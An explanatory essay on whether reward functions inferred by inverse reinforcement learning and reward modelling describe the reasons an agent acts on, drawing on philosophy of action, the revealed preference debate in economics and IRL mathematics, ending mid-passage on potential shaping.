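# Whether preferences inferred by inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling are the reasons an agent acts on

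## Reasons, preferences and reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers objectives from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. From a record of what an agent did, an IRL algorithm searches for a reward function under which an agent trying to maximise its reward would have behaved in roughly the same way. Preference-based reward modelling applies the same idea to judgements. People compare pairs of responses from an AI system and choose one from each, and developers train a separate model to give the chosen responses higher scores.

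Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling both produce numbers that account for choices. Treating those numbers as a description of what the agent cares about is a further step. Someone who always takes the coast road may like the sea view or may be avoiding a toll on the motorway, and a reward function that favours the coast road accounts for the habit either way. The question is when an inferred reward function captures the considerations the agent acted on, and when it only reproduces the choices.

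The observed agent is often a person whose values someone wants to learn. It can also be an animal, or an AI system whose aims someone wants to infer from its behaviour. Philosophers worked out the relevant distinctions for people, and they disagree about whether AI systems act for reasons.

### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acted. A merely explanatory reason is a fact that helps explain why the action happened but is neither normative nor motivating.

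*Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’* (2008), by the philosopher Maria Alvarez, gives an example that distinguishes motivating reasons, normative reasons and explanations of an action. A woman gives her cousin money because he tells her he needs it for the rent, but he is lying and wants a plasma television. Her motivating reason is that he needs rent money. This is not a normative reason for the gift, because he has no such need. The fact that she believed him explains the gift. Alvarez argues that her belief was not her motivating reason, because when the lie comes out she discovers that something she acted on was false, and it is still true that she believed him. The false thing is that her cousin was in need.

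Sometimes the explanation of an act includes nothing the agent saw as a reason to do it. In another of Alvarez's examples, Arthur shouts at a traffic warden because he is angry. His anger explains the shouting, but he did not treat it as a reason to shout. The explanation is even further from the agent's reasons when a speaker misses a talk because she forgot about it.

Good reasons and actual reasons can also differ when nobody has a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may be the Chancellor's own reason for doing so. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason still exists in the second case,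 but she does not act on it.

### Why a preference is not yet a reason

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a comparative evaluation by a particular agent, though there is a long dispute over whether it is a state of mind or only a pattern in choices. On either view, the ranking does not include the reasons for it.

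According to the same entry, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks will depend on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Suppose two people both prefer the wood, one to heat a house and the other to carve. If both are then given free central heating, only the first loses her reason for wanting the wood. An observer who knew only how they ranked the two piles would have no basis for expecting this difference.

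Philosophers mostly accept, in some form, that wanting something can be a reason to pursue it. For example, that you want to see red squirrels can be a reason to visit the Isle of Wight. Desire-based theories go further and tie normative reasons in general to what people desire. But in the stock example for those theories, Ronnie wants to dance, and the reason for him to go to a party is that there will be dancing. That fact supports his ranking of the party above an evening at home, so citing the ranking as his reason omits the fact that supports it.

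### Two senses of "only an apparent reason"

Philosophers usually use "apparent reason" to mean a false consideration that an agent acted on, such as the cousin's supposed need for rent money. Alvarez compares an apparent reason to a fake Vermeer, which is a painting but not a Vermeer. Other philosophers accept that a false proposition can be someone's reason. The label makes little difference to an observer trying to work out what the woman acted on, since on both accounts it was her cousin's supposed need. So "motivating reason" can cover both true and false considerations.

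The phrase has another sense, in which an observer wrongly attributes a reason to somebody. In Alvarez's example, Albert says he went to the library to borrow a book, but he actually went because Helen was there and he has a crush on her. He may be hiding this from others, or from himself. Anyone who believes him, or who merely sees him come out carrying a book, credits him with a reason he did not act on. Mistaken attribution is the main question here, because observers build reward functions, and one that accounts for Albert's movements may still leave out his interest in Helen.

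An agent's false belief and an observer's mistaken attribution are independent errors. An observer who reports that the woman paid because her cousin needed money for rent has attributed the right reason, even though the cousin didn't need it. Albert may really need the book, and that would be a good reason to visit the library, but it isn't why he went. Still, one error can lead to the other. Someone who saw the woman hand over the money and then saw the television arrive might conclude that she wanted to buy her cousin a television.

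### States, actions, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act so as to collect reward. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a car's lane and speed on a motorway and the positions of nearby vehicles. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking, and it leads, partly by chance, to the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name a single action or give each action a probability. The *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state. This number is called a reward, but it need not correspond to any pleasure or payment.

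Researchers model the agent as trying to make its total reward large over time, which sometimes means accepting a low number now for higher ones later. They usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, written γ, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

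$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $s_0, s_1, s_2$ are the successive states. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the two extremes: with γ at 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and with γ at 1 it considers all future rewards equally. Discounting also has a mathematical use. If γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds some limit, the sum stays finite even when the future has no end.

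In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They wrote that although they could both drive competently, they could not confidently assign weights to these factors.

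### What the two methods take in and put out

IRL infers a reward function from an agent's policy. It takes a description of the environment (the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states) and a record of behaviour, usually trajectories, which are sequences of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. It also needs an assumption about how behaviour arises from reward, for instance that the agent always picks the best available action, or does so most of the time with some random error. The output is a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumption were true, though usually many reward functions would do so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this informally by saying that there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing.

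In reward modelling, developers train a reward model on feedback from a user, and its scores serve as the reward for training an AI agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The feedback can consist of demonstrations, scores or preferences between trajectories, with preferences given as choices between two candidates. The reward model can also score behaviour that no user has judged. Leike and colleagues describe the approach as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

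Reward modelling therefore involves two agents, the person whose choices the reward model is learned from and the AI system trained with it. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage that someone who understands the reward function knows what the AI agent is optimising for. Even if this is true, it does not show that the function describes what the person had in mind when choosing.

### Three standards for an inferred reward

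IRL has had two purposes from the beginning. Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed IRL both as a way for a machine to acquire skilled behaviour and as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The neuroscientists Ashwood, Jha and Pillow use it for the second purpose, to understand how animals make decisions in complex tasks such as finding their way through a maze. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences must match the demonstrator's true intentions if the purpose is to understand an agent, whereas for imitation they need only help the machine imitate.

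It helps to have names for the different ways in which an inferred reward can succeed:

1. *Fit.* It predicts choices like those in the record.
2. *Transfer.* It predicts choices in circumstances that differ from those in the record.
3. *Attribution.* It names what moved the agent, so that the attributed reason is the agent's motivating reason.

Abbeel and Ng's method shows how far a learner can get on fit alone. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and $w$ holds the unknown weights. For any policy π, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. The value of the policy is then simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature totals lie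 within a small distance ε of the expert's totals, $\mu_E$. For every set of weights of length at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \varepsilon .$$

If two drivers spend the same amount of time in the middle lane, come equally close to the curb and collide equally often, they earn the same score however much each of those things matters. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward without knowing what that reward is. In each round, the algorithm looks for candidate weights under which the expert beats all the learner's earlier policies by the widest margin. But Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward, and that their guarantee does not depend on recovering it.

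Fit in this sense requires more than retracing the expert's path. Traffic on a real motorway is different each time, so a car that did only that would soon be in trouble. But the guarantee holds only for one environment, with one set of probabilities linking actions to outcomes. Matching the expert's totals there doesn't show what the expert would do if the environment changed.

Suppose a driver slows down outside a school where there is also a speed camera. A reward function that penalises speed near children and one that penalises speed near cameras fit her driving on this road equally well, so a car that only has to drive this road as she does can use either. The two functions predict different things if the council removes the camera, or if she drives past a playground that never had one. Anybody who wants to learn her values in order to act for her in places where she has never driven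 needs the function that transfers to those places. Reinforcement learning researchers have tended to regard the reward function, rather than the policy, as the most transferable description of a task, and Abbeel and Ng give this as a motive for learning it. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on having learned the right function, because a penalty on speed near cameras would transfer very badly if she cares about the children.

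The example also shows how a reward function could represent a reason. The features identify the reason, since a weight is not itself a consideration that a driver acts on. A heavy penalty on speed near children amounts to the hypothesis that she counts their nearness as a reason against driving fast. A reward function therefore cannot attribute a reason that is missing from its inputs. If the modeller has recorded road signs and cameras but not children, the fitted reward function will put the weight on the school sign instead, and it may still predict her driving very well.

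Steinhardt and Evans, discussing IRL on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, point out that machine learning is good at improving accuracy on observed signals but less able to show whether a model has the right values for unobserved variables. An agent's reward function is one such unobserved variable. Checking whether an inferred reward function predicts new choices, as with the vanished camera, is an indirect but often good test of attribution.

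Removing a consideration and checking whether the behaviour changes is not a conclusive test of whether a person acted on it, because another reason they already had can take its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons describes someone who hoovers early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may act on both considerations, or recognise both as reasons and act on only one. The second possibility was central to Donald Davidson's 1963 argument that reasons are causes of action. Suppose she acts only to annoy the neighbour. If the neighbour moves away, she will probably still hoover early, because her lack of time is now enough to move her. An observer would then wrongly conclude that annoying the neighbour had never been her reason.

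An observer can also know an agent's reason and still predict the agent's behaviour badly. For example, an observer who knows that Albert goes to the library because of Helen may still predict his visits badly if Albert has misread her timetable and goes on the wrong days.

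## What human choices reveal: the dispute over revealed preference

Economists were fitting functions to people's choices long before IRL existed, and they still disagree about what those functions describe. The agent they observe is usually a shopper. If she buys one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less, she *reveals a preference* for the basket she bought. A *utility function* gives each basket a number, and economists model her as buying the affordable basket with the highest number. The utility function plays roughly the same role as a reward function in IRL.

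### From utility to consistent choice

Paul Samuelson began the revealed preference programme in 1938 with *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had once thought of utility as a psychological quantity, but they had gradually dropped their assumptions about it, including that it could be measured. Samuelson wrote that without the psychology, using utility to explain behaviour was circular. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in the newest theory of the time, which was based on indifference, meaning which combinations of goods a consumer finds equally good. If economists could not learn about utility through introspection, many people would doubt that they could learn about indifference that way, so he wanted to start from choices alone.

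Samuelson's main condition is now called the *weak axiom*. If a shopper buys basket A when she could afford a different basket B, she must never buy B when she can afford A. He derived several of utility theory's consequences for demand from conditions of this kind, but one was missing. In utility theory, if a shopper is compensated for price changes, raising the price of tea by a penny changes her coffee purchases exactly as much as raising the price of coffee by a penny changes her tea purchases. In 1938 he doubted that this gap was important.

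Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 by extending the condition to chains of choices. If a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and so on down to Z, she must never reveal a preference for Z over A. Houthakker showed that this *strong axiom* and utility theory have the same implications for demand, so a shopper who satisfies it behaves as if she were maximising some utility function. The programme was meant to remove utility from economics, but his result showed when economists could still use it. Samuelson was content with this, and said he had always wanted a theory with the same empirical content as the old one but a firmer basis in observation.

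In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson gave the example of Galileo's ball, which rolls down a slope as if to minimise a quantity that physicists call action. This description helps physicists predict how the ball will move, even though the ball has no aims.

### A consistency test

Houthakker's result assumes that economists know what a shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out Afriat's theorem and its proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

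A shopper buys basket $x^t$ when prices are $p^t$, spending $p^t \cdot x^t$. She reveals a preference for $x^t$ over any basket that costs no more at those prices, and a strict preference over any basket that costs less. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences in which she also reveals a strict preference for the last basket over the first. By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function on which more is better would account for it.

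Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves. When apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, she buys 4 apples and 1 loaf. When apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, she buys 1 apple and 4 loaves.

| Prices (apples, loaves) | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

Each time, she could have bought the other basket and had 3 left over for more food. If more is better, her first purchase means that (4, 1) has the higher utility and her second means that (1, 4) does, so no utility function can fit both purchases.

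The condition that more is better is essential. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a utility function that assigns every basket the same number fits any purchases, since no basket the shopper passed up would have been better. So a test of consistency always needs some assumption about what the agent wants.

If the two pairs of prices are swapped, she buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the basket she buys costs 6 and the other would have cost 9. She could not have afforded the other basket either time, so there is no cycle and she passes.

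Afriat's method then supplies a utility function. It assigns each purchase a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t),$$

and it defines the utility of any basket $x$ as the smallest value of $u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$ over all the purchases. For this shopper both $u$'s can be 0 and both $\lambda$'s can be 1. With $a$ apples and $b$ loaves, this gives

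$$U(a,b) = \min(a + 2b,\; 2a + b) - 6 .$$

Both of her baskets score 0, and nothing else she could have afforded on either day scores more. But raising $u$ to 1 for the basket with more loaves also satisfies the inequalities, and that basket then scores higher. Raising the other $u$ instead reverses the ranking. So her purchases, though consistent, don't even determine which of the two baskets she likes better.

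More purchases at other prices would narrow this down, though not completely. Afriat also proved that if a list of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better, it also fits a concave one. A concave function never ranks a mixture of two equally good baskets below either of them, so purchases of this kind could never show that a shopper dislikes mixtures.

No number of such purchases would show whom she is shopping for. She may be feeding herself or buying what her housebound neighbour likes. Her reason for buying apples would differ, but the prices and quantities may be the same. Her purchases might change if the neighbour moved away, but an economist who recorded only prices and quantities would see an unexplained change of taste.

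### Three things people mean by revealed preference

In revealed preference research, economists commonly pick a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict choices among new options. IRL researchers do much the same with reward functions.

Some economists also hold that choices are the only evidence economics should use. Some hold that preferences, as economists use the word, are nothing more than patterns in choice, a view philosophers call *behaviourism* about preferences. On this view, to say that someone prefers coffee to tea is to say that she chooses coffee, or would choose it, when she can have either. The view applies only to the technical term, so an economist who holds it can still use "prefer" in its ordinary sense in everyday conversation.

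*Mentalists* think that preferences are real mental states that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that a mentalist can consistently accept choices as the only evidence, just as archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. But they see no good reason to restrict the evidence to choices, because what scientists can observe changes over time and people's verbal reports may also be relevant. Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 2008 defended a "mindless economics" in which two theories that predict the same choices count as the same theory. By that standard, "she shops for herself" and "she shops for her neighbour" are different theories only if they predict different choices in some situation.

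### The argument from belief

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that he likes wasabi has misunderstood him and will probably wrongly predict what he will eat next. To infer his preference correctly, the observer needs to know what Sam believed. Critics of behaviourism conclude that preferences can't simply be patterns in choice, because if they were, knowing someone's choices would be enough to establish their preferences.

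The philosopher Francesco Guala describes a similar case with two diners. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but also goes to Bella Napoli, because he wrongly believes Vesuvio is closed.

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends the behavioural reading of preference, accepts part of this. She argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about options (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). They should describe the options as the agent sees them, including any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. On this view, Tony chose among the restaurants he thought were open, and Sam chose something he thought was avocado. Preference itself can still be a pattern in choices between options described this way.

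Daniel Hausman, the best-known defender of a mentalist account of preferences, objects that on this view Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and that nobody can tell from their behaviour what each was choosing between. Inferring people's beliefs from what they do also requires assumptions about what they want. Thoma's rule for including features is open to another objection. The perceived features that change someone's choice are presumably the ones she cares about, so an economist who lists them has already learned something about her motives. A behaviourist might answer that experiments on choice can identify those features without any theory of motives. But anyone who ran them would have done much of the work of finding the agent's reasons.

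### The argument from causality

If a diner's preference is only a pattern in her choices, saying that she ordered the vegetarian dish because she prefers it means only that she chose it because she chooses such dishes. Economists often cite preferences as causes, but a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up.

Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, one explains a choice by showing how it fits into a pattern with others. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes a similar remark from 1949 by the economist Ian Little, who held that a map of England explains the terrain even though it is made from nothing but that terrain. Such explanations are useful, but Thoma, who is sympathetic to them, grants that they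 give neither the cause of a choice nor the agent's reason for it.

Others have tried to show that behaviourists can give causal explanations too. On one popular account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, and would rather toss a coin for a coffee than for a tea. Her first choice does not explain the second on this account, because if someone jogged her arm and she picked up the tea by accident, nobody would expect her to want to toss a coin for tea as a result. Both choices depend on something in her that the jog would not change, and a behaviourist who identifies preferences with choices cannot call it a preference.

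Dietrich and List have a more general argument for mentalism. The best available theories of economic decisions include states that motivate action and play the part of preferences. In other sciences, people who accept a theory normally accept the unobservable things it relies on, such as electrons, unless they have independent grounds for doubting the theory. They conclude that economists should treat preferences as real, while allowing that their models simplify them. This is a reasonable argument that something lies behind the choices, but it does not establish which considerations moved the agent. Dietrich and List treat that as a further empirical question and have built a formal model of motivating reasons to help answer it.

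### Politeness and other motives

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes the medium apple from a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple if the large one is gone. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because the guest picks the medium apple over the small one in the first case and the small one over the medium in the second. Both choices make sense because it is polite not to take the largest apple on offer, though the same person would take it at home.

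An economist can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "a medium apple when there is a larger one" and "a medium apple when it is the largest" as different options. Dietrich and List point out that several explanations then fit the choices equally well. The guest may care about such combinations of object and context, may be following a norm of politeness, or may want the host's approval. Sen would add *commitment*, his term for acting on a principle even at the expense of one's own welfare.

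The explanations can still predict different behaviour in other situations. A guest who wants approval might take the large apple when nobody is looking, but a guest who is leaving it for somebody else would not. The two guests would also give different reasons if asked, provided they answered truthfully. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker between models that match only the behaviour and models that also match the process behind it. Wakker thinks the second kind is more likely to remain useful when researchers turn to new questions.

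Inconsistent choices can sometimes give a motive away. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes someone who cares little about a charity but doesn't want to look selfish. The options are:

- an even chance of $10 for herself,
- a certain $6 for the charity,
- a one-in-four chance of $24 for the charity.

If the only alternative is the certain gift, she can take the gamble for herself and pass as someone who enjoys risk. If the only alternative is the long shot, she can take the same gamble and pass as someone who dislikes risk. When all three options are available, neither excuse works, because someone who enjoys risk would choose the long shot and someone who dislikes it would choose the certain gift. She may then give to the charity after all. A utility function over the three options can't represent this pattern, but it makes sense once one knows what she is trying to hide.

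### Coffee and tea

Thoma's own example is more ordinary. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though she could have had either on each day. Her flatmate can easily explain why. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to keep her nerves down.

Suppose a woman chooses coffee on some days and tea on others. A decision theorist who lists her options only as "coffee" and "tea" will get contradictory preferences. She isn't indifferent between them, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if it had been slightly harder to find. To make her preferences consistent, the theorist has to describe the options in far more detail, for example as tea on a day with an important meeting, when she isn't running late, isn't using up the last bag, and so on.

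Thoma argues that such detailed preferences explain very little. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says "because I preferred it", an adult who asked why still doesn't know whether the new card completes a set, helps in a later game or is just prettier. A full description of the card doesn't help either, because it doesn't separate the features that attracted the child from the ones the child merely put up with. Real explanations rely on more general attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, which bear on many choices. An observer can infer those attitudes from a pattern of choices without supposing that the detailed preferences exist in the person's mind.

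People probably often don't have in mind the preferences that a decision model attributes to them. Someone who makes coffee half asleep may be thinking only of coffee, and may never have formed a view about coffee on mornings without meetings. A mentalist reading of decision theory is hard to apply to her, while a behavioural reading applies easily to her and to the rats and pigeons that researchers have also studied using the theory. Thoma treats the preferences in the model as a starting point for working out people's reasons, so she is not denying that people act for reasons.

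Hausman defines a preference as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*, meaning a ranking that covers everything the agent regards as relevant. He replied to Thoma in 2023 that the level of detail is a problem for both sides. An agent may have chosen only coffee on one day and tea on the next, and someone who has watched her for weeks may still be surprised when she has a sore throat and drinks tea on a quiet day. Economists idealise when they treat preferences as the same in every context, which is harmless as long as the circumstances they neglect don't affect the choices in question.

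Hausman argues that including hypothetical choices doesn't help Thoma either. To predict what an agent would choose, one has to assume that she is already disposed to choose in a certain way if she comes to believe that certain options are open, and Hausman considers that disposition a mentalist preference. He also notes that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. No single voter decides who wins an election, but voters' preferences about the winner explain their votes. When the candidates change, a voter's last vote helps predict her next one only because it is evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities.

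*Functionalists* defend mentalism differently, by holding that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether or not the agent is aware of it. Thoma objects that the detailed preferences of decision theory don't play the role that desires play in everyday explanation. A functionalist can reply that economic theory, rather than everyday psychology, may define the role. On this view, the preference of someone who drinks coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings is the whole mechanism that produces both choices, even though part of it is inactive on a quiet morning. Suppose an economist observes her only on quiet mornings and fits a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits every observed choice but misdescribes the mechanism, which also produces tea before meetings.

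The example is a problem for behaviourists who count only actual choices. Behaviourists who also count hypothetical choices can reject the economist's function too, because she would choose tea before a meeting. Once both sides accept hypothetical choices, they will agree about most predictions, and much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call a disposition a state of mind. Whatever they call it, her disposition to drink tea before meetings might come from a wish to stay calm or from a habit she copied from a colleague.

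### What carries over to inverse reinforcement learning

The dispute over revealed preference matters mainly when someone uses an inferred reward to explain behaviour or to predict it in new circumstances. If the aim is only imitation, as with Abbeel and Ng's learner, the reward function is just a means of matching the expert driver's performance, and a behaviourist can easily accept that.

The argument from belief then applies in full. IRL methods typically assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are accurate. If Sam eats wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado, the algorithm will infer a reward for wasabi, and a robot cook that relied on it would serve him more. A modeller can solve the problem by relabelling the spoonful as apparent avocado, but only if they already know about his mistake. Watching whether he takes a second spoonful would help them detect it.

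The argument from causality applies in part, because "She took that road because her reward function favours it" can be as empty as "because she prefers it". But reward functions in IRL usually score states, so they predict a choice only when combined with a model of where each action leads. The same reward function can therefore predict what a driver will do after a road closes. Hausman thinks economics avoids triviality in the same way, by deriving preferences between actions from beliefs and preferences about their consequences. These predictions are trustworthy only if whatever produced the old choices still operates after the change. A modeller who relies on them must therefore assume that the agent has some lasting disposition, and can't consistently say that the reward function merely redescribes past behaviour. But the disposition need not be a reason, since Galileo's ball would also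 roll predictably down a new slope without having a reason to.

Hausman accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, though these dispositions have different causes. He limits his mentalist account to people. So researchers can test a language model's choices for consistency, or fit a reward function to them, without first settling whether the model has a mind.

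Sen's problem may be harder to notice in IRL than in economics. The apple guest's choices fail a strict consistency test, so an economist can at least tell that something is missing. Many IRL methods allow for random error, so such a method, given only the sizes of the apples, would still return a reward function and treat some of the guest's polite choices as mistakes.

Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading is least useful to people who want to find reasons with IRL, because it depends on economists being able to leave the agent's motives out of the model. A reward function made of weighted features includes those motives. If it gives a positive weight to the taste of coffee and a negative one to jitters before a meeting, it represents the agent as choosing coffee for the taste and despite the jitters. That may be correct, but the modeller can no longer claim to be only summarising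 behaviour. The record must also include mornings when one possible reason for her choice is present without the other. If her flatmate always finishes the coffee the night before her meetings, the algorithm can't determine whether she drinks tea to stay calm or because there is nothing else.

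## How inverse reinforcement learning works and what it leaves open

An observer usually can't tell which reward function an agent has, even if they know the rule by which the agent turns rewards into behaviour, the agent's discount factor and how the environment responds to each action. People who study human behaviour rarely know this much, and having to work out the rule as well makes the problem harder.

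### When a policy is optimal

The simplest rule is that the agent always takes a best available action. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test of whether a reward function fits such an agent. Let $R$ list the reward for each state, and let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under policy π. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from then on. It equals the reward now plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

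The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so an action is only as good as the states it leads to. If $P_a$ is the table of probabilities for taking action $a$, then π is optimal exactly when, for every action and in every state,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 .$$

In other words, no other action leads to more valuable states on average than the one the policy picks.

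Suppose a woman can be at her desk or in her garden, and can stay or move at each step. She always goes to the garden and stays there. The condition then requires only that the garden's reward be at least as high as the desk's. Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the desk meet it, and so do 100 and 99.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also make her policy optimal, because every policy is equally good when nothing earns any reward. The same is true of any constant reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further observations can never rule out a constant reward, however many environments the observer tries. Economists rule out the equivalent, a constant utility function, by assuming that more is better.

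Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin, with a penalty that pushes most rewards towards zero. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, the garden gets 1 and the desk gets 0. These values are a sensible guess, but they would be the same for a woman who loves her garden and for one who only slightly prefers it to her desk.

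### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always take the best action. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for this by making better actions more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)} .$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea, the agent chooses coffee 73% of the time when β is 1, and over 99% of the time when β is 5.

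*Maximum causal entropy* IRL leads to a very similar formula, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng's learner matched. Many policies produce the same totals as the expert, such as the same amount of time in the middle lane. The method picks the policy with the highest entropy, whose actions are least predictable, because that policy adds the fewest assumptions to what the observer has seen.

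To solve this problem, one attaches a weight to each feature as a penalty for failing to match the expert's total. These weights turn out to be the weights of a reward function. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form, with $1/\alpha$ in place of β and a "soft" version of $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The soft version allows for the agent's own future randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. Someone who knows they make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train.

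The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, calculates the policy they imply, and works out the feature totals that policy would produce. If the expert spends more time in the middle lane than the policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on the middle lane. It repeats this process until the policy's totals match the expert's. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Ziebart and colleagues applied an early version to Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

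Zero reward is no longer a solution for most behaviour, because under these models it would make the agent choose at random. But Rawat and Rust describe another solution that always works. With α at 1, set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If someone presses a button 90% of the time and waits otherwise, a reward function can assign each action the natural log of its probability, which is −0.11 for pressing and −2.30 for waiting. This reward function fits her behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond it, an example of the circularity that Samuelson complained about in utility theory.

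### Keeping every candidate

Bayesian IRL avoids choosing a single reward function. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $D$ is the record of states and actions and $\pi_R$ is the policy that $R$ would produce, usually under the Boltzmann model. The result is a probability for every candidate. Gleave and Toyer note that the method is hard to scale and that, as of 2022, researchers had only demonstrated it in fairly simple environments.

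Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning represents uncertainty better, but it can't distinguish between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Suppose a driver slows down outside a school with a speed camera, and an observer initially thinks she is four times as likely to care about the children as about the camera. If both hypotheses predict the same driving on this road, the odds will still be four to one after a thousand trips.

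Researchers can also use a prior without having chosen it. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin rule gives the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes that the agent cares about few things.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. In the Boltzmann model, scaling the rewards up does make the agent choose the best action more reliably. But behaviour depends only on the product of the rewards and β, so an observer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards. This ambiguity is harmless because it is only a choice of units, like dollars or cents.

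*Potential shaping* is more troublesome. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

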